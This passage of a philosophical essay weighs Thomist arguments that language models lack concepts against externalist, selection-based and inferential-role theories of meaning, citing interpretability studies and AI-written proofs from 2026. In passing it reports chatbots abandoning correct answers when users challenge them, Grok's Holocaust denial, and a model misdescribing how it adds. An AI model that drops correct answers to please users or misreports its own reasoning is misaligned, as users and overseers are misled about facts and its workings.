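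The claim is defensible if it means that a model's sentences have meaning because of conventions that people established and maintain. A materialist can accept this, and it is equally true of human writing. If a mathematician had written the same ten pages, the words would have had the same meanings from the same source. The difference would be that the mathematician *meant* the theorem by them. Whether a model can mean anything by its words depends on premise 3, and the borrowed meanings of those words are no evidence either way. Kurland's subtitle reads, "The machine says much and means nothing. The meaning is ours." The second sentence is true of what the words mean in English, but it does not establish the first.

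## Whether a model's words could have meaning of their own

Even if a model's words borrow their meanings from English, the model might also mean something by them. That depends on what gives any state a meaning. Philosophers have proposed several theories that do not mention an intellect, and a language model could qualify under some of them. A Thomist who thinks that models mean nothing has to show that these theories are wrong or that models do not meet their conditions.

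### Referring through a community

Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech, but Putnam pointed out that they can still talk about elms. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech," the statement is false, so "beech" refers to beeches even when the speaker could not pick one out. The word refers to beeches because the speaker belongs to a community that has long used it for those trees, and because ordinary speakers defer to experts who can recognize them.

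Kripke gave a similar account of names. Someone attaches a name to a thing, and other people learn the name from one another, so each later use traces back through a chain of speakers to the thing. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete in 1931. In fact Gödel did. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. Although what he believes about the man fits Gödel, the history of the name connects his word to Peano.

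Philosophers call such theories externalist, because they make reference depend on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen use them against the argument that a model trained only on text cannot connect words with things. If ants happened to trace the sentence about Peano in the sand, their marks would refer to nobody. But people wrote the strings in a model's training text as part of a practice that goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether the model's own words refer to him depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, and they do not settle whether it does.

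Kripke added a condition that might exclude models. Someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. A person who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think the condition can require only an implicit intention, of the kind a small child has. Others drop the condition. According to a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, since developers build models to continue past patterns of use, and Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough.

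In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) support a similar conclusion with cases in which people say what they do not mean. A doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child who has a test at school, but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions, although the doctor never meant to give any. If the doctor's sentence can have a public meaning without a matching intention, a chatbot's sentence can too.

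A Thomist can accept all of this. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's *words* refer from whether the *model* refers, and Stone and Stojnić set aside what a chatbot itself means. Reference through a community is also borrowed, so it gives a model's words derived meaning at most.

### Do people borrow in the same way?

People's thoughts can also derive their meaning from language. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) imagine a woman named Alex who thinks, "Quarks come in three colors." She could not think about quarks until she learned that part of the language, and her thought is about quarks because the sentence was already about them. So her belief seems to have derived meaning. If it is still a real belief, then derived meaning does not prevent a model from having beliefs.

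This is a good argument against anyone who denies that models mean anything simply because they got their words from us. But Alex also relies on concepts of number, kind and part, which she did not get by deferring to physicists. Similarly, someone who cannot recognize an elm still knows what a tree is. A person who deferred to others about every word would be like the tourist reading aloud from a phrase book, and a Thomist can say that a model is in that position. This reply assumes that people have some concepts they did not get from others, which Cappelen and Dever would dispute. Even so, a speaker may be able to defer to others about "elm" and still mean something by it without being able to do the same for every word she uses.

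Another of Mandelkern and Linzen's examples poses a problem for the obvious view that unborrowed concepts come from experience. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen for reading and sending text, and in time learns to converse. Most people would presumably say that Izzy has joined our linguistic community and can refer to Peano.

If they are right, a lack of contact with things does not by itself prevent a model from referring to them. Thomists would credit Izzy with an intellect, because Izzy is human. But Aquinas held that people get their concepts from phantasms, and Izzy has no phantasms of apples or trees. Perhaps Izzy could start from what the screen supplies, such as shape, number and order, and reach other concepts by description. A model receives much the same input as Izzy, so the Thomist has to say that the two differ in intellect, not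 in experience.

New names pose a further puzzle. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald point out that a model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and name one of its parts. Nobody has used the name for that part before, so the model did not inherit the connection. Millière and Buckner report that Lederman and Mahowald's solution is to credit a model with beliefs and intentions if that gives the most manageable explanation of its behavior.

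A Thomist can often explain such cases without intentions. If the model writes "Call the left antenna Bobo," the words "the left antenna" already refer to a part of the drawing, so the new name can get its reference from borrowed words. The Thomist can also object that explaining behavior by intentions may be useful even if the intentionality is only as-if. Lederman and Mahowald's solution works if having an intention is nothing more than being best explained as having one, but Thomists deny that.

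### Causes, triangles and trilaterals

The community theory explains how people pass words along, but not how anyone's thoughts first came to be about things. On the simplest causal theory, a state is about whatever typically causes it. A symbol in the brain means *triangle*, for example, if triangles typically cause it.

This theory has no clear implication for a model trained only on text. The word "triangle" is the immediate cause of the relevant internal state, and actual triangles are earlier causes, since people saw them and wrote about them. But a triangle also affects a human brain only indirectly, through light and the retina. A causal theorist has to explain why the resulting thought is about the triangle and not the light, and that explanation might also allow a model's state to be about triangles, even though the causal chain is longer.

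The example of triangles and trilaterals, which Feser used against Leftow, comes from John Haldane, and it counts against causal theories of both brains and machines. A causal theorist might explain the difference between the concepts of a square and a circle by the different effects that squares and circles have. But triangles and trilaterals are the same figures, although it takes some geometry to establish that, so a difference in effects can't explain the difference between these two concepts. Haldane considers the problem completely general because there are indefinitely many ways of thinking about any natural object or property. He concludes that nature does not contain enough distinctions to account for all the distinctions between concepts.

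A materialist has a good answer to the example itself. The concept of a trilateral includes the concept of a side, and the concept of a triangle includes the concept of an angle. Sides and angles have different effects. The letter N, for example, has three strokes but only two angles, so a device that counts strokes and a device that counts angles would give the same number for every triangle but different numbers for the N. Concepts that apply to exactly the same figures can therefore differ because they have different parts, and those parts can have different causes.

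Haldane can repeat the objection for concepts that have no parts. The materialist also has to say what it is for a system to combine *three*, *side* and *closed figure* into one concept. Saying that trilaterals cause the concept does not explain this.

### The frog and the fly

Simple causal theories also have trouble explaining mistakes. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, usually flies but sometimes bees or pellets. If the neural state that triggers the snap is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies, bees and pellets, and the frog is never wrong. Millière and Buckner explain that this is a serious defect because a state that cannot be incorrect is just an effect of its causes and does not represent anything.

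The American philosopher Ruth Millikan and others try to solve the problem with natural selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. Likewise, frogs have their snapping mechanism because it helped earlier frogs catch flies. If the function of the neural state that triggers the snap is to register flies, then the state is in error when a pellet sets it off. The theory thus supplies a standard of correctness that nobody had to set, which materialists could not find in the structure of an adding circuit.

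Ancestral frogs caught flies by snapping at dark specks, and most dark specks in their ponds were flies, so it is unclear whether evolution selected a detector of flies or a detector of specks. Only the edible specks helped frogs survive, which makes "speck" a poor candidate for what the detector represents, but "fly," "insect" and "frog food" all fit the history about equally well. Thomists regard a frog's sensing as bodily and as directed at things without using concepts, so they can agree that selection explains roughly as much meaning as a frog has. But they object that a history like the frog's does not rule out other insects, as the human concept of a fly does.

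Training resembles selection in some ways. It adjusts a network's weights to improve its results, so an internal state may persist because of what it contributes to them. On reference, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests that a causal link to the world inherited through human text may not be enough for intrinsic meaning unless a model's states have also acquired suitable functions through learning or selection.

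Millière and Buckner describe how researchers can test for representation in a model that has to continue "The keys to the cabinet." The verb should be "are," because its subject is "keys." Researchers train a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. They then remove that information and see whether the model starts choosing the wrong verbs. If the model chooses the wrong verb without interference, they can check whether its internal activity matched the pattern for a singular subject, and whether correcting the pattern corrects the verb. On a selection theory, such a mistake could count as a misrepresentation, much like the frog's response to a pellet.

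That state concerns only words. Butlin doubts that learning to predict text could give a model states with the function of tracking anything else. Mollo and Millière answer that later training can, because when human raters reward factually accurate answers, training strengthens states that contribute to accuracy about the world. On their view, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to have such states.

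Training on human ratings raises the frog's problem again. Raters reward answers that seem accurate to them, and most of those are accurate, so it is unclear whether training selects for truth or for approval. There is evidence that it selects partly for approval. Stone and Stojnić cite findings that chatbots often abandon correct answers when users challenge them, and trace this tendency to training on human preferences. The problem is smaller when a program checks mathematical answers, since the correct answer is then nearly always the one rewarded. A selection theory would therefore make mathematics one of the best places to look for meaning in a model, whereas Ross thought a machine's lack of thought was easiest to demonstrate there.

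Thomists reply that an artifact's functions come from outside it. On their view, the developers' choice of what to reward gives a model's states functions only in relation to the developers' purposes, just as a mousetrap's spring has a function only in relation to its maker's purposes.

But a thing can have a function of its own even if people selected it for that function. Shepherds bred dogs for their own purposes, and sheepdogs still herd by nature. A Thomist will reply that a sheepdog is a living substance and a model is not. That difference is relevant, but it makes the reply depend on what kind of thing a model is, not on the fact that people directed its training.

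### Meaning from a role in inference

Another theory holds that a symbol's meaning comes from how a thinker uses it. The word "and" is the simplest example. Someone who accepts "It is cold and wet" can infer that it is cold and that it is wet, and someone who accepts both of those can infer the whole sentence. On this theory, using a word according to these inferences makes it mean *and*, without any causal contact with an object called "and."

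This theory also accounts for Haldane's example. The concepts of triangle and trilateral apply to the same figures but play different roles in reasoning. "It is a trilateral" immediately implies that a figure has three sides, but it takes a further step to conclude that the figure has three angles. With "It is a triangle," the order is reversed.

The theory is promising for models trained on text. Piantadosi and Hill, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarize, point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent. They argue that such concepts get their meaning from how they relate to other concepts, and that people's writing provides plenty of evidence about this. A model could therefore learn those relations without seeing anything.

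Meaning cannot consist only of a word's role in inference, however. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from the word "water," but they would have been talking about different liquids. A combined theory could hold that a word's history determines what it refers to and its role in inference determines how people think of it.

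Another difficulty for the theory is that if every inference counts toward meaning, a change in one belief could change the meanings of all one's words. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed a version of the theory, also required that a system's symbols mediate between sensory input and behavior. A chatbot that only exchanges text does not clearly meet this requirement, though a robot might.

For a Thomist, the main question is whether a model infers anything. On this theory, a symbol means *if* because the thinker reasons with it by modus ponens rather than by a rival such as "modus quonens." If Ross is right that no physical process can have one of these forms rather than the other, then none can give a symbol the required role. So a materialist must answer his argument about rival functions before using the theory to refute him.

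A step that works the same way whatever it operates on, as in the row of identical adding units, could be part of an answer. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment that found something comparable in a trained network. The researchers gave the network short programs in which one variable gets its value from another, which may get its value from a third, and the network had to follow the chain to the end. At first it relied on shortcuts tied to particular contents, but it later developed a mechanism that did not depend on which variables or values were involved. The researchers confirmed that the network was using this mechanism by intervening on its internal activity.

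There is evidence that models trained on ordinary text can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that what they have learned about the world can override it when a valid conclusion is unbelievable. People make similar mistakes. These findings count against the claim that neural networks can only associate one piece of text with another. They do not refute Ross, because he could accept that a machine has a general mechanism and still deny that the mechanism has exactly one pure function.

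### Dennett on borrowed human meaning

Dennett argued that human meaning is derived too. He imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect their hibernating body until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and make decisions that its builder could not foresee. A follower of Searle would say that the robot's states have meaning only because of the builder's purposes. But Dennett thought that our relation to our genes is much like the robot's relation to its builder, since evolution shaped us as machines for preserving genes. If the robot's meaning is derived, so is ours. Cappelen and Dever make a related point about perception. Alex's visual experiences give her beliefs about particular things because evolution selected her perceptual system for representing them, so the source of their content lies outside her.

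The argument uses "derived" in two ways. A sentence has derived meaning because it means something only while people use or interpret it in a certain way. Evolution explains how people came to have minds, but it does not interpret their thoughts, just as a child inherits eyes from its parents but does not need them in order to see. Searle held that his distinction did not depend on whether the surroundings help to determine what a thought is about. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge this, but they see no principled way to draw the distinction so that human states fall on one side and a model's states on the other.

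The reply to Dennett also applies to models. If a human thought can have original meaning even though evolution produced it, then a model's state could have original meaning even though training produced it. People interpret a model's outputs, but nobody assigned meanings to most of its internal states, and for the most part nobody interprets them. If those states mean anything, it is not by convention. A Thomist would therefore be wrong to call their meaning derived, and has to say either that they mean nothing or that they are directed at things only in the way that a frog's states are.

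Dennett's claim that *nothing* has original meaning is harder to defend. It faces the same charge of self-defeat as the denial that thought is determinate. It also makes all meaning derived but leaves no source for it, since evolution has no meanings of its own to pass on. Dennett could say that meaning developed gradually out of states that had none, as French developed out of Latin without a first speaker. That view is sensible, but it makes human meaning original in Searle's sense, though it comes in degrees and is never perfectly definite. A language model could then have some meaning of its own, though less than a person has. A Thomist has to reject this gradual account, mainly on the ground that concepts are determinate in a way no physical state could be.

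### Criticism of debunking arguments

Several recent works criticize common reasons for denying that language models have minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two strategies for denying this. One argues from a model's failures, and the other from how the model came about or how it works.

In the argument from failures, a model is like a student who does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The natural conclusion is that the student memorized the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure may have other causes. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry," but they receive the word as tokens, such as "str," "aw" and "berry," rather than letters. People make predictable mistakes too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two," although the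 story is about Noah. Cappelen and Dever likewise argue that children's odd answers do not lead anyone to deny that they have minds.

These replies do not affect Ross's argument, because it never relied on errors. Thomists who use it therefore gain nothing by collecting examples of chatbots' mistakes.

The other strategy is to say that a model only predicts the next token, or only multiplies matrices. Millière and Buckner call one version of this the "redescription fallacy," which treats a system's training goal as a complete description of what the system does. Cappelen and Dever compare such claims to saying that a van Gogh painting is just pigment in oil. Grzankowski and colleagues add that predicting text can itself be a reasoning task, for example when the text is a syllogism about Socrates missing its last word.

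These criticisms do apply to Kurland's comparison of a model to a rulebook and Lazzari's description of its calculations, if either is meant to show on its own that a model cannot understand.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a mechanical explanation makes an appeal to understanding unnecessary only if the two explanations compete. Anyone who says that they compete in a model has to say the same about neurons and beliefs in humans, or explain why the cases differ. Thomists explain the difference by saying that human thought involves more than neurons. Philosophers developed the arguments for that view without language models in mind, so the reply is not ad hoc, but it is only as strong as those arguments.

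A different criticism applies to the Thomist argument more directly. Some skeptics claim that a mind requires a certain feature, such as a body, which models lack. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that it is often hard to prove that a model lacks the feature, and that cognitive science rarely supports confident claims about what a mind requires. Both replies apply to the Thomist, for whom the required feature is an immaterial intellect. It is plausible but not certain that models are wholly physical, and the claim that only something immaterial can have concepts is open to doubt. Thomists do argue for that claim, and *Deflating Deflationism* does not discuss their arguments. It also allows that skeptical strategies it has not considered may be stronger. But its criticism does put the burden of proof on the Thomist.

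Grzankowski and colleagues argue that it can be reasonable to credit models with beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense. A belief in this sense is an internal state that represents something as being the case and has the right effects on other states and on behavior. Thomists could accept that models have something of this kind, since they already hold that a dog can expect its dinner without having concepts.

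The comparison with dogs is weaker, however, if a model's states also combine into something like judgments and lead to one another by general steps of inference, because Thomists hold that this does not happen in dogs. A Thomist would then have to say that the model's states only resemble judgments and inferences, and would have to rely on Ross's argument that no physical process has the definite form that real inference requires.

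## What the arguments predict about machine abilities

Ross's argument sets no limit on what a machine can do. If it is sound, a calculator only simulates addition, but a simulation can give the right answer every time. The same goes for proofs, translations and legal advice. So accepting the argument is no reason to expect less of future machines.

Other writers infer limits on what machines can do from the claim that machines have no concepts. This inference also requires the premise that nothing without concepts could produce the outputs in question. Thomists can reject this premise. Aquinas thought that clocks and animals can behave as if they reasoned, because a mind has arranged their movements.

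### Klima on new concepts

Klima states his limit in terms of four features of human languages. Grammar generates endlessly many expressions from a finite vocabulary (generativity), and the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts (compositionality). Speakers can introduce new simple words whose meanings are not built from existing ones (productivity) and give old words new meanings to suit their purposes (malleability). Klima holds that an AI system can use a language that has generativity and compositionality, but not one that has all four features.

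Klima argues that a machine can only reprocess concepts that people have already formed, because forming new simple concepts takes abstraction, which he thinks only an immaterial intellect can perform. He admits that this limit may seem narrow, since children normally form concepts like *dog* or *round*, and most people wouldn't call that creativity. But he argues that metaphors, analogies and new scientific ideas depend on this basic kind of abstraction, so machines cannot produce those either.

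The extension is weaker than the original claim. Klima allows that people can give a machine existing concepts, to the extent that its words can reproduce their meanings. He himself stretches the word "malleable" from metal that a hammer can shape to words that speakers can reshape. He does not explain why a machine that already has the ordinary use of a word could not stretch it in the same way.

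Klima also suggests that the intellect explains why a human baby learns to talk and a chimpanzee raised in the same environment does not. This assumes that lacking an intellect affects behavior. But language models, which he thinks have no intellect either, converse far better than any chimpanzee. Klima could say that models get their concepts from human words, but the chimpanzee hears human words too. So something other than an intellect must explain why the model succeeds where the chimpanzee fails. A materialist can ask whether something similar explains why the child succeeds.

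### Menuge and Snell

The *Religions* article *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* makes a similar claim from a different standpoint. Its author, Angus Menuge, is a philosopher at Concordia University Wisconsin, a Lutheran university. He is an Augustinian dualist but says that his arguments do not depend on that view. He accepts that models recombine human work impressively, but argues that they cannot use universal concepts to find a possibility that is not derived from existing things. The Catholic Herald (2026) published a blunter version, that AI cannot generate anything from outside its training.

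Some of Menuge's examples of human originality look like recombinations of existing ideas. He says that Leonardo da Vinci knew of machines and flying creatures, and conceived of a flying machine. His better examples are Einstein, who gave up the assumption that space is Euclidean, and Gödel, who found a way to express statements about arithmetic within arithmetic itself. He calls such changes to a field's basic assumptions "transformational creativity," a term he takes from the philosopher Margaret Boden.

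He gives two reasons to doubt that AI will achieve it. One is that models can only learn from particular examples, whereas people can abstract a universal such as greenness and imagine it where they have never seen it. The other is an experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained a model on its own output. By the ninth generation, a text about English architecture had degenerated into repetitions of "jackrabbits." This shows that training a model on its own uncorrected output destroys information, but a model can learn from corrections. In mathematics, for example, a program can reject the model's invalid proofs.

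Menuge also proposes testing whether a machine could invent a coherent alternative world, as Tolkien did, given only what it can take in physically from the actual world. He predicts that it could not. However, Tolkien had heard and read many stories, all of which reached him through his senses. Denying the machine stories would make the test harder than the one Tolkien passed, but if it may have them, its input starts to resemble the text that developers already use to train language models.

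He also argues that a student who has understood why modus ponens is valid will not abandon it after months of exposure to fallacies, whereas a model retrained on fallacies will soon abandon it. But retraining changes the model's weights, which is more like altering the student's brain than showing the student bad arguments. A fairer comparison would test whether the model accepts fallacies given in its prompt.

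The Catholic philosopher R. J. Snell appealed to errors of a different kind in July 2025, after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok denied the Holocaust and called itself "MechaHitler." As Quackenbush reports in *Catholic analyst*, Snell wrote that the episode showed that artificial intelligence is not intelligent. He also expected that as AI failed to do what was promised, more people would see that its makers' materialist view of the mind was wrong. The episode is poor evidence that AI lacks intelligence, because human beings have denied the Holocaust too, and Thomists do not doubt that human beings have intellects. And if AI's failures count against materialism, as Snell's expectation implies, its successes should count in materialism's favor.

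### Proofs that nobody had written

By late 2026, those successes included proofs of famous open problems. One of these problems concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger table, both formulas have one product for every way of choosing entries with exactly one from each row and one from each column. The determinant adds half of these products and subtracts the other half, while the permanent adds them all.

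The determinant has a shortcut, so the number of steps grows only as a power of the table's size, *n*. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, a claim now written VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic released an AI-written proof on November 23, 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, explains Anthropic's result. The proof shows that any calculation of the permanent by additions and multiplications needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps for large *n*, where *c* is some positive constant. With logarithms to base 2, a fixed power n^k equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, so the number of steps outgrows every power of *n*.

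Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives a first impression of the method. Each proof has a difficult "compression" or "shortening" step and ends with diagonalization, a nineteenth-century technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, a research program that mathematicians developed with this problem in mind.

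A proof of the unique games conjecture that OpenAI released in October seems to contain a stranger invention. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are extremely hard to solve even approximately. The proof also has a version in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code." A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can test it. She called this one recursive and "alien," and said it was neither of the codes that specialists would have expected.

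Other results relied more on existing work. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, used an approach that two human mathematicians had developed. Another AI result disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *A Discovery by Accident?* describes how the disproof drew on three bodies of mathematics that nobody had combined in this way.

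These proofs refute the Catholic Herald's claim if "outside its training" means anything not in the training text. If new combinations do not count, the proofs don't refute it, but the claim is much weaker, because much of human mathematics also combines known ideas. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch joked that AI, "as opposed to most mathematicians," merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly.

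Menuge has another reply. He says that any apparent leap by a machine will trace back to new information from a creative human being. People can check this claim against particular cases. In November 2026, three computer scientists published a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. Aaronson quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas entirely, "with minimal human intellectual intervention." People had posed the problem and written the earlier papers, but human discoverers also depend on other people for those.

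### What would count as a new concept?

Defining a new word is too easy a test of whether a model can form new concepts. If a model defines a "stubborn prime," it builds the meaning from existing words, so the term is not productive in Klima's sense. The same is true of the new code in the unique games proof, since each new object in a Lean proof has to be defined in terms of earlier ones. So no such proof could refute his narrow thesis about simple concepts. But by that standard, human mathematicians rarely form new concepts either.

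Klima's broader claim, that machines cannot produce new scientific ideas, needs a different standard. A reasonable one is that a new concept should make something possible that wasn't before, and should be useful to other people for further problems. The new code meets the first condition, but it is too early to tell whether it meets the second. By this standard, AI has probably formed new mathematical concepts already. Klima could insist that an intellect must also grasp the concept, but then he would no longer be describing a limit on what machines can produce.

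Menuge's position is stronger if he restricts his claim to transformational creativity. Humans posed the questions of VP ≠ VNP and the unique games conjecture, in terms that humans had invented. Answering them did not overturn the basic assumptions of a field, whereas Gödel's work did. These examples therefore don't refute the claim that AI will not do what Gödel did, though very few people have done it.

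Fortnow makes a more specific prediction of this kind without appealing to the soul. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he says that solving the P versus NP problem will need new techniques that AI will not find on its own. The problem asks whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He admits that he has underestimated AI before. In 2022 he thought it was far from being able to fill in the details of his proofs, and he did not imagine that it would be finding proofs itself within five years.

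A correct proof does not show that whoever produced it understands it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult proof as a graduate student, then having nothing to say when his advisor asked for the intuition behind it. A Thomist could say that he had followed the *ratio* without enough *intellectus*. But his advisor discovered this by asking him for the intuition, and people can ask models for it too. Fortnow finds that the chatbot Claude explains OpenAI's proofs better than the original papers do. If a good explanation is evidence of understanding in a student, a Thomist needs a reason to disregard it in a model, such as the model's training on human explanations.

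### How models add

Researchers can also look inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out that the sum ends in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

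In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that other models represent each number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. One of the circles works like a clock with ten hours, on which nine hours after 6 is 5. The models add by combining the positions of two numbers into a position for their sum. The researchers tested this account by changing the models' internal activity and observing the effect on their answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found a less unified method, a collection of rules of thumb that each apply to a certain range or pattern of numbers.

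None of these mechanisms closely resembles the row of identical adding units, which materialists can offer as a physical basis for addition without limit. A mechanism that works only for fairly small numbers does not rule out a rival function like quus. However, a model can write out a long sum and work through it column by column, and the step it repeats may then be much more like what each adding unit does.

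Defenders of Ross cannot use the two-path method as evidence that models do not really add, because Ross would have denied that a model adds even if the researchers had found a perfect row of adding units inside it. The model's mistaken account of its own method is more useful to critics. It suggests that the model learned what to say about addition separately from how to add, so its reports about its own reasoning are weak evidence of what it does.

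### Features shared across languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the same internal activity appeared in all three languages, including features for smallness and for opposites, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the feature for "small" with one for "hot," the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. A larger model shared more of its features across languages than a smaller one.

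This finding recalls Aristotle's remark that words differ between peoples but express the same things. It also counts against Menuge and Feser's description of models as tracking strings of characters. The English and Chinese words for "small" have no characters in common, so the shared features can't be tracking spelling. They may track a common pattern of use, and Feser can still deny that this amounts to a concept.

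A newer study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The text never states how many characters a line has so far, and tokens do not come labeled with their lengths, but the model learned from examples to represent this count and compare it with the line's maximum length.

A defender of universality can grant all of this. A feature may respond to smallness in general and still be a particular pattern of activity in a particular machine. A materialist who inferred that the feature is itself a universal because its content is general would also commit the content fallacy. But the defender can no longer say that a physical system can represent only particular things. The defender can still claim that the system lacks real concepts, but has to argue for this, because the experiments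 are compatible with either view.

### What could count against the arguments

Evidence could count against some arguments that machines are limited. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) are materialists who hold that machines will never have general intelligence. They argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human intelligence comes from a complex system, whose behavior mathematics cannot adequately model. In such a system, past data may be a poor guide to the future. They illustrate one part of the problem with a repeated bet that multiplies a gambler's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average result grows by 5% a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss together multiply the money by 0.9.

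They accept that failures on benchmarks cannot prove that general intelligence is impossible for machines. But they also make a testable prediction, that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material. The proof of VP ≠ VNP was absent from everyone's training material, so this prediction has failed as a general claim. Their main thesis could still be true, because it concerns open-ended environments, and mathematics is much more orderly.

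Ross's argument makes no such prediction. No performance could count against it, and neither could any mechanism researchers find, because the mechanism would be physical and so, in Ross's view, indeterminate. This is not a fatal defect, since theorems aren't tested by experiment either, but it means the argument depends entirely on its premises, which people can still dispute.

But a defender who relies on this immunity cannot cite chatbots' blunders as support, as Snell did, or reassure anyone that some kind of work will always need a human being. If forming new concepts makes a visible difference to what a speaker or scientist can do, machines' abilities could give Klima reason to reconsider his thesis. If not, his thesis is as safe as Ross's, but it cannot explain why children learn to talk and chimpanzees do not.

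Thomists also lose some of the traditional evidence for the intellect. If a machine without an intellect can talk and prove theorems, speech of the kind Braine relied on no longer shows by itself that the speaker has an intellect. Thomists can still appeal to people's firsthand knowledge of their own thinking, but as machines learn to do more, there is less human behavior that only an intellect could explain.
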